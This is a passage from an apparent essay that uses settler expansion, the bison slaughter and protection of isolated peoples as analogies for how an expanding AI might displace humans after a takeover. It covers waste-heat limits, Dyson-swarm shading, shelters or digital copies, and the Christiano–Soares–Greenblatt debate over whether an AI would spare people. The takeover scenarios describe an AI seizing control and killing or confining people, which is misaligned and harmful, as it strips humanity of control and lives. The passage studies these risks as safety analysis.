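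Michigan had about 32,000 settlers in 1830 and 212,000 in 1840, so their number doubled every 3.6 years. Belich argues that Indigenous peoples often coped with slower colonization for generations, but that booms like this one overwhelmed them. A nation that made an agreement with Michigan's settlers in 1830 was dealing with nearly seven times as many people by 1840.

Yet most of Michigan's Native people avoided removal in the same decade, because settlers were less eager for land there than in Georgia. Fast growth alone did not decide the outcome in Michigan either. It was most dangerous where settlers also had a reason to take land quickly.

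Individual settlers in the United States often had reason to hurry. A settler who had borrowed at 10 percent a year lost money every month the land stood idle, and the best sites went to whoever claimed them first. The country as a whole could have waited. Jefferson expected it to have room for a thousand generations, and after the 1840s no other power was likely to take the land between the Mississippi and the Pacific. But settlers were competing with one another, and the government rarely stopped them.

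The clearest example is the California gold rush, which followed the discovery of gold at Sutter's Mill in January 1848. California's non-Native population grew from about 14,000 at the time to nearly 100,000 by the end of 1849. It doubled every eight or nine months, about as fast as Binder's estimates for an automated economy, though California grew through migration.

No federal law governed gold claims on public land, so miners made their own rules. A miner could usually hold one small claim in a district, and kept it only while he worked it. Latecomers had to look for a worse site or wait for someone to leave. In *California Gold* (1947), the historian Rodman Paul estimated that a miner earned about $20 a day in 1848, $16 in 1849 and $10 in 1850. A miner who started in 1850 rather than 1848 could therefore expect to earn half as much a day. The gold would have stayed in the ground, so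 California as a whole would have lost much less by waiting.

Native people lived in the goldfields before the miners arrived, and many of them mined gold too. Richard Mason, the military governor, visited in the summer of 1848 and reported that more than half of the roughly 4,000 people working there were Native. In 1849 newcomers, many of them from Oregon, began attacking Native miners and driving them out. The miners' rules protected whoever came first, but the newcomers rarely applied them to Native people.

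California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1873, according to Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016). Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, and settlers, militias and soldiers killed thousands of people directly. Most of California was still thinly settled when the killing began, but miners wanted particular streams and hillsides before other miners arrived.

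## When expansion destroys what incumbents live on

Gold miners in California washed so much mud and gravel into the rivers that they ruined many salmon runs. Native people downstream lost a source of food because of miners who may never have seen their villages and had no use for their land.

People live partly on things that reach their land from elsewhere, such as migrating herds, river water, a stable climate and sunlight. A power that wants to leave them enough to live on has to limit what it does to those things wherever it operates, and this can require it to give up far more than staying off their land would. If it sets no such limits, it can displace them without taking their land or even knowing they are there.

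### How the bison disappeared

The clearest case is the North American bison. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) estimates that the continent had 25 to 30 million in the sixteenth century. Those east of the Mississippi took more than 100 years to disappear, while the 10 to 15 million that remained on the Great Plains were gone in little more than ten. By the late nineteenth century, fewer than 100 were left. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) starts from a lower figure of about 8 million and puts the survivors at fewer than 500. Nobody counted the herds at the time, so these numbers are all rough.

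By 1869 the Union Pacific Railroad had given hunters easy access to the interior, but European buyers had little use for bison hides because turning them into leather took too much labor. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a commercial way to tan them. Macmillan's *Buffalo Hide Imports* puts British and French imports at about 3.5 million hides from 1871 to 1878, with more than a million in 1875 alone. Hunters had cleared the middle plains of bison by the spring of 1874 and killed off the southern herd by 1879. The Sioux held their last bison hunt in 1882, and the last herds were gone a year later. That autumn many white hunters spent hundreds of dollars on equipment for another season but found no bison.

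A herd can collapse this quickly even if hunters kill only slightly more than it can replace. Suppose a herd of 10 million grows by 10 percent a year. Hunters can kill 1 million animals a year without shrinking it. If they kill 1.5 million a year, the herd shrinks and produces fewer calves each year, and the last animal dies during the twelfth year.

Several Plains nations had tried to protect their hunting through treaties in the late 1860s. They gave up large territories but kept the exclusive right to hunt the herds, and many treaties barred settlers from killing bison. The United States did not enforce these terms. Because the herds traveled long distances, hunters could also destroy a nation's food supply without entering its reservation.

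### Trade or policy

Most hunters killed bison to sell the hides, and the trade, which supplied tanneries in London, did not depend on anyone wishing to harm the Sioux. But some American army commanders wanted the bison gone. According to Feir and colleagues, they believed that Native people would not settle on reservations while they could still hunt, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot bison for food, sport or practice. Hide exports from the northern herd were only a tenth of those from the southern one, possibly because soldiers killed many northern animals without selling the hides.

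Historians disagree about whether this amounted to a government policy. According to Connect Savannah, David Smits thinks it did, while William Dobak questions Smits's reliance on memoirs. Little written evidence exists, which Smits attributes partly to General Philip Sheridan's habit of giving potentially embarrassing orders orally.

Congress tried to slow the slaughter. In June 1874 it passed a bill barring non-Native people from killing female bison in the western territories, but President Grant never signed it. During the debate, one congressman reminded the House that the secretary of the interior considered it impossible to civilize Native people while the bison remained. Two bills to tax the hides also failed.

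The market for hides best explains when the slaughter began and why it was so fast, while official hostility helps explain why nobody stopped it. Taylor likewise blames both European demand and American policy failure.

Stoneberg Holt (2019), in *Response to "A Rebuttal to 'Reinterpreting the 1882 Bison Population Collapse'"*, argues that hunters' recorded kills are millions too few to account for the collapse, so disease probably killed many bison too. She thinks the disease was worse because Native people no longer managed the grazing. This is a minority view, and it is hard to test because the data on the herds are so poor. If she is right, fewer of the deaths were deliberate, but the collapse still left the people who lived on bison hungry.

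### What happened to the people who relied on them

Feir and colleagues measured the harm by comparing nations that lost the bison with nations that had never relied on them. They counted a nation as exposed if its homeland overlapped the area where bison still lived in 1870 and bison had been one of its main foods. The Mandan, for example, lived among the herds but mostly farmed, so they did not count as exposed. Because the United States had colonized the comparison nations too, the study measures the extra harm from losing the herds.

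The best evidence is height, which reflects how well people ate as children. Around the 1890s, a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas measured thousands of Native Americans across the continent, and Feir and colleagues used nearly 9,000 of these records. Among people born before 1870, those from bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than the others. Feir and colleagues then compared people born before and after 1886 in each group. They chose that year, three years after the last herds disappeared, because families could store pemmican for about that long. Relative to the others, the bison nations lost 2 to 3 centimeters, or roughly their whole advantage.

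The 1900 census also shows that, among mothers born after the slaughter began, the share of children who had died was about 16 percentage points higher for those from bison nations than for those from other nations. Working-age men from bison nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. From 1945 to 2019, income per person on these nations' reservations was still about 25 percent lower than on other reservations, a gap of around $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars.

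The height result is the most convincing because it compares each group with its own past. The two groups' heights had followed similar trends before 1870, although the estimates for individual periods are imprecise. Boas may not have measured a representative sample. He also couldn't measure children who had already died, so the true effect on growth may have been larger. The census and income results compare different nations at the same time, so other differences between the nations could more easily explain the gaps. But the income gap remained after Feir and colleagues adjusted for geography, war, railroads, land cessions, the Dust Bowl and later federal land policy.

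The loss of the bison did lasting harm partly because people had few ways to adapt. Native Americans generally needed a federal agent's permission to leave their reservation. The government promoted farming, and some agents resisted attempts to take up cattle ranching. Government food supplies were inadequate or never came, and some communities ate their horses or collected bison bones to sell for fertilizer. Among bison nations, those farther from a bank in 1870 still had lower incomes more than a century later. Feir and colleagues conclude that access to credit helped people move into other work.

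These nations survived, and many kept some land. They were still displaced, because they had lost their means of life.

### Waste heat

An AI-run economy could make Earth unlivable in a similar way, by using too much energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A data center, for example, turns its electricity into warm air or water. Waste heat is a negligible cause of global warming today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat grows with energy use, even if the energy comes from nuclear fusion or other carbon-free fuels.

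Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Balbi and Lingam estimate the eventual warming as

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q*/(*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1]

where *T*₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat, *Q* is the waste heat per square meter, *S* is the strength of sunlight and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects. Today *T*₀ is about 288 kelvin (15°C), *S* is 1,361 watts per square meter and *A* is about 0.3.

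Suppose *Q* rises to 35 watts per square meter. Then 4*Q* is 140 and *S*(1 − *A*) is 953, so the expression in round brackets is 1.147. Its fourth root is 1.035, so the temperature rises by 3.5 percent of 288, or about 10 degrees. An output of 35 watts per square meter over Earth's whole surface is about 18,000 terawatts, roughly a thousand times what humanity uses now. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of warming.

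| Eventual warming | Waste heat per square meter | Energy use on Earth | Doublings from today's 18 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 3.3 watts | 1,700 terawatts | 6.6 |
| 7°C | 24 watts | 12,000 terawatts | 9.4 |
| 10°C | 35 watts | 18,000 terawatts | 10 |
| 35°C | 139 watts | 71,000 terawatts | 12 |

The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that after about 7°C of warming, some regions would at times become so hot and humid that people could not shed their body heat, even in the shade. After 11 or 12°C, the same would happen where most people now live. So energy use on Earth would threaten human life on a large scale somewhere between 12,000 and 20,000 terawatts.

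The real limit is probably lower, because the formula leaves out effects of warming that cause further warming, such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square meter. Climate scientists expect this to cause around 3°C of warming, but the formula gives only 1.2°C. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, about 7,000 terawatts would cause 10°C of warming. An economy that keeps doubling would reach that level only one or two doublings sooner than the formula implies. The oceans take time to warm, so the full warming would come some years after the energy use that caused it.

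If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach 18,000 terawatts in about 700 years. Balbi and Lingam find that growth at about this rate would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years. An automated economy that doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, would reach 18,000 terawatts in ten years.

Solar power adds less heat, because Earth would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight falls on ground that reflects 30 of them. If a solar panel there reflects only 5, Earth absorbs 25 watts more than before. At 20 percent efficiency, the panel produces 20 watts of electricity, so it adds 1.25 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. A typical nuclear plant releases about three. Covering all the world's land with such panels would leave no farmland, however much it warmed the surface. By Balbi and Lingam's method, the warming would be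 about 7°C. This is probably too high, because clouds do much of Earth's reflecting and the panels wouldn't change that.

Heat also gives an AI a good reason to move its industry into space, where it can keep adding radiators. But machines can tolerate much hotter surroundings than people. At 35°C of warming, the average temperature on Earth would be about 50°C, and many machines could still operate. Energy use would have to double only twice to go from causing 10°C of warming to causing 35°C. An AI that restrained itself only to protect its own equipment would therefore probably act too late to save us.

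The expanding power could avoid most of the harm by capping its energy use on Earth at, say, 1,700 terawatts and doing everything else in space. It would lose little if its factories in space were ready by the time it reached that cap. Otherwise it would have to wait for them, and how much the delay mattered would depend on its patience and its rivals.

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that industrial by-products that wreck the climate are a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. The arithmetic supports him on timing, since waste heat becomes deadly after about ten doublings of today's energy use, while capturing the Sun's entire output would take 44.

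### Sunlight and the swarm

A Dyson sphere would probably be a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm inside Earth's orbit could leave Earth in the dark. Soares expects the biosphere would then freeze.

To keep Earth lit, the AI would need to leave a gap in the swarm. At any moment, Earth blocks a disc of sunlight containing less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Over a year, this disc sweeps out a ring around the Sun. If *r* is Earth's radius and *a* is its distance from the Sun, the ring covers *r*/*a* of the sphere of radius *a* around the Sun, or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times the area of the disc.

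If the AI left the whole ring empty, it would never have to account for Earth's position, but it would lose about 16 billion terawatts. With a gap that moved with Earth, it would lose only about 170,000 terawatts. An AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's output for our sake would leave the moving gap but would not leave the whole ring empty.

These shares are minimums, and they apply to collectors just inside Earth's orbit. Closer to the Sun, the gap must be much wider, because light reaches Earth from all parts of the Sun's face, which is 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, the gap would be about 860,000 kilometers across and take up 14 parts in a million of the swarm. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through the gap and missed Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance would pass between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days, and would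 have to turn edge-on for up to six and a half hours each time. For as long as anyone lived on Earth, the AI would also have to clear away broken collectors before they drifted into the gap.

Leaving a gap for sunlight wouldn't be enough to keep Earth livable. The swarm would eventually turn most of the energy it collected into heat and radiate it away. If it radiated this heat equally in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it now gets from the Sun. Added to the sunlight coming through the gap, this would warm Earth by more than 50°C, by Balbi and Lingam's formula. Without the gap, Earth might stay warm, but plants can't grow on infrared. So the AI would have to both leave a gap and aim its waste heat away from Earth.

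Exponential growth would also make the shading hard to notice in time. A swarm that doubled in size every year would block less than 1 percent of Earth's sunlight seven years before it blocked all of it. People who wanted the AI to leave a gap would need to secure its agreement long before the dimming was noticeable.

### Three ways to keep people alive

The AI could also keep people alive without preserving Earth's environment. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks the options by how much the AI would have to give up for each. The table shows his ranking and adds what each option would mean for the people spared.

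| What the AI preserves | Share of its eventual resources | What people would keep | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth | Their homes, farms, climate and sunlight | Any say over what happens beyond Earth, and perhaps on it |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | Their bodies and each other | The land, the outdoors and the ability to feed themselves |
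| Digital copies only | Perhaps a trillionth or less | Their memories and personalities, if the copies are accurate | Their bodies, and control over the machines they run on |

Preserving Earth would come closest to leaving people alone. The AI would have to limit its heat, pollution and mining, and keep sunlight reaching the planet. People could go on farming and fishing, and most other species could survive too.

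In shelters, people would depend on the AI for air, water and food. The bison nations were in a similar position after the herds were gone, when they needed permission to leave their reservations and relied on rations that might not arrive. An AI could treat people much better than that, but people could do little about it if it didn't.

Shelters might also be hard to provide early on. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If crops grown under electric lamps turn 2 percent of the electricity into food, feeding one person takes 5 kilowatts, and feeding 8 billion takes 40 terawatts, more than twice what humanity uses now. Growing microbes for food might take much less. But an AI in a hurry could shelter 10,000 people instead of 8 billion, in which case the human species would survive but all but about one person in 800,000 would die.

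If the AI scanned people's brains and ran the results as software, it isn't clear that those people would survive. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person or only someone very like them. Greenblatt counts copying as survival if people consent to it, or would accept it after thinking it over, and as death otherwise. He also counts it as death if the AI rewires people's brains without their consent so that they have wildly different preferences. Even people who were happy to be copied would depend on whoever ran the computers, who could pause or alter the copies.

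Humans could survive in several ways and still be displaced in all of them. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought putting humanity in an alien zoo would be much the same as taking over the rest of the universe and leaving us alone. But zoo animals depend on their keepers for food and can't leave. Shulman replied to Soares that an AI wouldn't need to confine people to the solar system or hold back their technology, since it would give up little by doing neither. That would be much closer to leaving people alone, but the AI would have to want more for them than survival.

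Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction therefore doesn't measure how likely people are to keep their land, climate or control of their food after an AI takeover. Even if Earth were preserved, people would have sunlight only as long as the AI let it reach them.

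## Whether caring a little is enough

An indifferent AI would take anything that yielded more than it used up, so after an AI takeover people could keep what they live on only if the AI wanted them to or somebody else gave it a reason to let them. In 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares debated whether an AI would have even a very weak preference for sparing people.

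### Christiano's case for a small motive

Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of total resources by killing humans. For comparison, the world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a billionth of it is $100,000 and a trillionth is $100. He thinks most societies would pay much more than $100 a year to preserve the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

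An AI could therefore care about people far less than we care about almost anything and still leave us alive. Christiano expects AIs to have many messy preferences, as humans do, and thinks one of those preferences could easily be about the civilization that built them. He could imagine putting the chance that an AI cares this much as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

He also pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to study, and that humans do care a little about weaker creatures. He estimated that we would give well over a millionth of our resources to respecting their wishes. One example isn't much evidence, but AIs share some of the same influences, since developers train them on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly.

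People also eat cows, but Christiano answers that people kill cows because they get something they want from it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a superintelligent AI would have no comparable use for people. Horses may be a better comparison, because machines took over most of their work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Soares notes that the horses still around survive because some people like them.

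### Why Soares thinks slight care is hard to instill

Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them. But he thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. He points to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so an AI won't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. He also points to the fragility of value, the idea that if a powerful AI's goal leaves out one part of what people care about, the result can be terrible.

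On this view, the hard part is aiming the preference at actual people, and a weak preference is no easier to aim than a strong one. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for making users smile. A weak AI can do that only by being pleasant to talk to. A superintelligent AI might get more smiles by building artificial smiling faces, whether it spent a billionth of its resources on smiles or all of them.

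Greenblatt thinks developers are reasonably likely to produce a slight preference in AIs for respecting people's wishes, even if they do only the alignment work needed to sell a product. A commenter on his notes for Redwood Research objected that alignment would then be 90 percent solved, since developers would only have to strengthen the preference. But a preference worth a billionth of an AI's resources would almost never change what the AI did in ordinary work, so developers would struggle to detect it, let alone strengthen it. For the same reason, behavioral tests of current AIs are unlikely to show whether Soares or Christiano is right.

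Christiano found one argument against his own view compelling. Evolution mostly shaped human kindness before people were very intelligent, while developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. If kindness made an AI perform worse, this training might eventually remove it. He doubts that the argument works unless kindness is a disadvantage in training.

### A share of everything or a weak preference

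Eight billion people need 100 watts each to stay alive, or about 800 gigawatts in total. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would spare this energy only if it cared more about keeping people alive than about anything else it could do with the energy. They point out that most people could easily give the nearest anthill all the sugar it needs, but don't.

Their answer assumes that an AI compares the possible uses of each resource and picks the best one. The commenter who warned Greenblatt that a billionth of the reachable galaxies can still be a whole galaxy made the same assumption and gave this example. Suppose you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Unless you get tired of peaches, you buy only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of your fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans in it might likewise choose the extra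 galaxy every time.

Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. Caring slightly, for him, means being willing to give up a tiny share, whatever its absolute size, and he thinks people often care this way. He says even someone fairly utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

The commenter accepted that this describes people, and groups that have to bargain among themselves, but thought it fit poorly for an AI that learns by reinforcement, through trial and reward. Another commenter found it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to amounts, because the same habit would damage its abilities elsewhere.

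The disagreement matters a great deal for the argument from abundance. An AI that will give up a share *s* of its resources *R* spares people if *sR* is larger than the cost, *C*, so a larger total helps if *C* is fixed. But the main cost is probably delay, which loses a proportion of everything within reach. Call that proportion *c*, so that *C* = *cR*. The AI then spares people if

*s* > *c*

and the total has dropped out. Now suppose the AI has only a weak preference, and values human survival at some fixed amount *v*. It spares people if

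*v* > *cR*

If an AI cares about people only as much as some fixed number of stars, people are less safe when it can reach more stars. For example, an AI might value our survival as much as a million stars. If saving us delayed its expansion by a month, it would lose the chance to reach more than ten billion stars, so it would let us die. If it could reach only our galaxy of about 100 billion stars, and the delay put the same proportion out of reach, it would lose only about two stars, so it would save us.

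Abundance therefore helps only if the amount the AI is willing to give up for humans grows with its wealth. A family that gives away a tenth of its income gives more when it earns more, but someone who would pay $50 to rescue a stray cat may not pay any more after winning the lottery. We can't infer which pattern an AI would follow from Christiano's examples of human spending, because nobody has ever had to choose between a good cause and the resources of a galaxy.

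An AI willing to give up small shares might also fail to protect people if too many things had a claim to those shares. If ten billion causes each needed a billionth of everything, the AI could satisfy only a tenth of them. One commenter noted that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have to protect whole ecosystems, which takes more than building shelters for humans. Greenblatt adds that organizations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when those priorities need few resources. He thinks an AI might be better at it, but that one could also intend to keep people alive and never get around to it.

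### Caring in the wrong way

An AI that cared a little about people might also change them instead of leaving them alone. Soares thinks that if humans met a young alien civilization, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than grant its wishes. People who preserved a forest might also want to stop its animals from suffering, and end up with a forest unlike the one they set out to save.

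Greenblatt's critic with the peaches listed other things an AI might want to do with Earth, such as growing its economy, curing cancer, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Training could make these preferences at least as strong as a wish to keep people alive. Another commenter said that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet, and wondered whether an AI that wanted humans around would settle for an imitation of them.

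Even an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might not save anyone alive today. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a defender of the argument conceded that a stingy AI could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives.

Christiano thinks this worry misunderstands ordinary kindness. If you try to help someone and they hate what you are doing, you normally stop and try something else. He expects an AI that tries to respect people's preferences to also have some respect for their independence, without having to work out what they would want after endless reflection. This partly persuaded Soares, who moved somewhat toward thinking that an AI would alter people instead of killing them, though that is not the outcome Christiano had in mind.

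Leaving someone alone also takes less understanding than improving their life, which supports Christiano's view. But an AI rebuilding the solar system couldn't spare people by doing nothing, so it would need to care about Earth in particular.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs take over, there is about an 85 percent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive isn't enough at about 20 percent, because the AIs might be impatient, in a race, or bad at acting on minor preferences. He concludes that there is about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

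He then adjusts for a 30 percent chance that AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 percent. He also adjusts for the possibility that some AIs might not want to grow quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, and adds two other causes of death.

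| Cause of death after an AI takeover | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he guesses that 35 percent of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive. A small motive would do little to reduce the deaths in the last two rows, because an AI fighting for control has much more than a billionth of its resources at stake.

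Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 percent of his confidence in small motives to trade, and 40 percent to AIs caring about people for their own sake. An AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would trade for them, or because it suspects that it is in a simulation whose operators would reward it. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. Soares doubts that such trading partners would use their resources on us, and thinks many would be content with stored copies of our brains.

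In later comments Greenblatt was less optimistic. He gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough reason to do so, assuming that AIs take such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two reasons were independent and his assumptions held, the chance that AIs would have at least one of them would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 percent, almost the same as before. But he agrees that they are correlated, and the assumptions could fail, so the combined chance should be lower. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 percent.

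One reader of Greenblatt's notes saw at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons. Replacing the 85 percent in Greenblatt's first step with 15 percent lowers the result from 68 percent to 12 percent.

John-Clark Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if AIs take over. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, because people would resist if an AI began boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airline accidents, where about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also notes that when current AIs defy people, they often seem to be hallucinating or playing a malicious character, so a rogue AI might not calmly weigh human lives against galaxies.

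Levin's 89 percent depends heavily on what counts as a takeover. Counting futures with no takeover, he gives a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He doesn't show how he gets 89 percent from these, but if half of people die on average in the middle group, and takeovers happen only in the first two groups, the result is (0.29 + 0.04)/0.37, or 89 percent. If a tenth of the futures with few deaths were also takeovers, it would fall to 76 percent.

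Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive, though they don't give a percentage in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend about to drink poison and shouts "You'll die!" even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what anyone does about AI, since people would lose control of their future either way.

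All of these figures are judgments, since nobody has seen an AI takeover, and Greenblatt himself describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative. Multiplying the guesses together makes it easier to find where people disagree, but doesn't make them more accurate.

### When London cared and the frontier did not

Britain's Proclamation of 1763 is one case in which powerful people cared a little about incumbents. It closed the land west of the Appalachians to settlers and condemned the "great frauds and abuses" of earlier land purchases. Britain mainly wanted to avoid expensive wars, and its ministers gave up very little, since they had no use for the land themselves.

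Enforcing the boundary was harder. Britain had a few thousand soldiers to watch an enormous forest, and settlers kept crossing. In 1767 George Washington called the Proclamation "a temporary expedient to quiet the minds of the Indians" and asked a surveyor to find him good land on the far side. The next year, Britain moved the boundary west by buying land from the Haudenosaunee, though the Shawnee and other nations hunted there. In 1772 the army abandoned Fort Pitt, its main post on the upper Ohio, to save money.

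Australia had a more openly humanitarian policy. In 1837 a committee of the House of Commons reported that colonization had been a disaster for Indigenous peoples across the empire. Britain then appointed a chief protector and four assistants for what is now Victoria, an area slightly larger than Great Britain. Courts generally refused to hear Aboriginal witnesses because they couldn't swear a Christian oath, so the protectors could rarely get a settler convicted of killing anyone. The government closed the office in 1849, while the district was losing most of its Aboriginal people.

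New Zealand had a protector from 1840, but at first he also had to buy Māori land for the Crown. George Grey abolished the office in 1846.

The British government cared enough to pay a few salaries, but not enough to police its own settlers. Sparing the incumbents required that policing, which would have cost far more than the land was worth to anyone in London. A single AI might need much less effort to spare people, because its copies could share its goals and wouldn't need an army to restrain them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar assumption, that AIs could stop their successors' goals from drifting. If there were several AIs that wanted different things, one that cared about people would be in much the same position as London.

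### India's islands

India has protected the Sentinelese, hunter-gatherers who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, more successfully. The island is about 64 kilometers west of Port Blair, the regional capital, and its people have consistently refused contact, as Dole describes in *Inside North Sentinel Island*. India has more than 1.4 billion people and could easily take the island, but it forbids anyone to land there. In December 2026 the newspaper Daily Thanthi asked how census workers could count people who warn visitors away with bows and spears.

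India has been willing to accept some trouble for this policy. It didn't prosecute the Sentinelese for killing the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018. More recently, a young American landed on the island and left a can of cola, hoping to introduce its people to modern life. He spent three weeks in an Indian jail, Dan Hashmonai (2026) reported for the Israeli broadcaster Reshet 13.

India also forgoes land and timber in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands. Manish Chandi, who worked with communities there for decades, explains in Mongabay's *India's isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that nobody has logged or settled the tribal reserves, which hold some of the region's richest wildlife as a result. But trawlers and poachers often enter the surrounding waters and take sharks, lobsters and turtles that the islanders need for food. Keeping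 loggers and settlers off the land is therefore not enough to protect the islanders' food supply.

The Shompen, who live in the forests of Great Nicobar at the southern end of the same island chain, are in more danger. The government plans a large development there that overlaps with their homes and foraging grounds, and Chandi says they haven't consented to it. Unlike North Sentinel, Great Nicobar is a good site for a container port because it is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

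India is responsible for both peoples, so its willingness to tolerate isolated groups can't explain the difference. The location's value is a more likely reason, though the Sentinelese also defend their island, and Great Nicobar has had mainland settlers since 1969. India may never have had a strong reason to end North Sentinel's isolation.

### Brazil's forests

Brazil has generally avoided contact with isolated peoples since 1987, and its Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, tries to keep outsiders off their land. One such people, the Kawahiva, live in the state of Mato Grosso. According to Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026), Funai confirmed in 1999 that they were there and began the process of marking out their territory in 2001. Its agents finished in July 2026, after 60 days of cutting a path around the land and putting up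 about 140 signs.

The Kawahiva territory covers 411,000 hectares, about one part in 2,000 of Brazil, which is almost half a million times the one-billionth share in the argument about AI. Yet in the 25 years it took to mark the boundary, loggers and land-grabbers invaded and cleared forest, and logging companies opposed the temporary orders meant to keep them out. In the last known invasion, in 2023, a farmer cleared four or five hectares. Many people near the territory were unwilling to give up anything for the Kawahiva, even though the country gave up this much land.

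Gold miners have done more damage in the Yanomami territory in the far north, an area larger than Portugal that Brazil recognized in 1992. By 2022 an estimated 20,000 illegal miners were working there, polluting rivers with mercury and spreading malaria. President Jair Bolsonaro, who favored mining on Indigenous land, did little to stop them. His successor declared a health emergency in January 2023 and sent police and soldiers to remove the miners. The territory had the same legal protection under both presidents, but they differed in how much they cared about enforcing it.

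On November 16, 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people came out of the forest in Arariboia, a recognized Indigenous territory in northeastern Brazil, and asked for yams. Their Guajajara neighbors gave them food and worried that some of the children and older people looked very thin, according to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026). Funai activated an emergency plan and said it would continue to respect the Awá's right to decide for themselves.

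Guajajara volunteers have patrolled Arariboia against illegal loggers for years, and gunmen killed one of them in 2019. Campaigners quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Troubling' Sign as Isolated Awá Seek Yams in Rare Contact* (2026) saw the Awá's visit as a sign of threats to the forest. Sarah Shenker of the Indigenous rights group Survival International told Mongabay that the Awá usually have plenty of water and game in November, so it was strange for them to come out then. Some people thought they were hungry, but Shenker cautioned that only the Awá could explain why they came. They soon went back into the forest.
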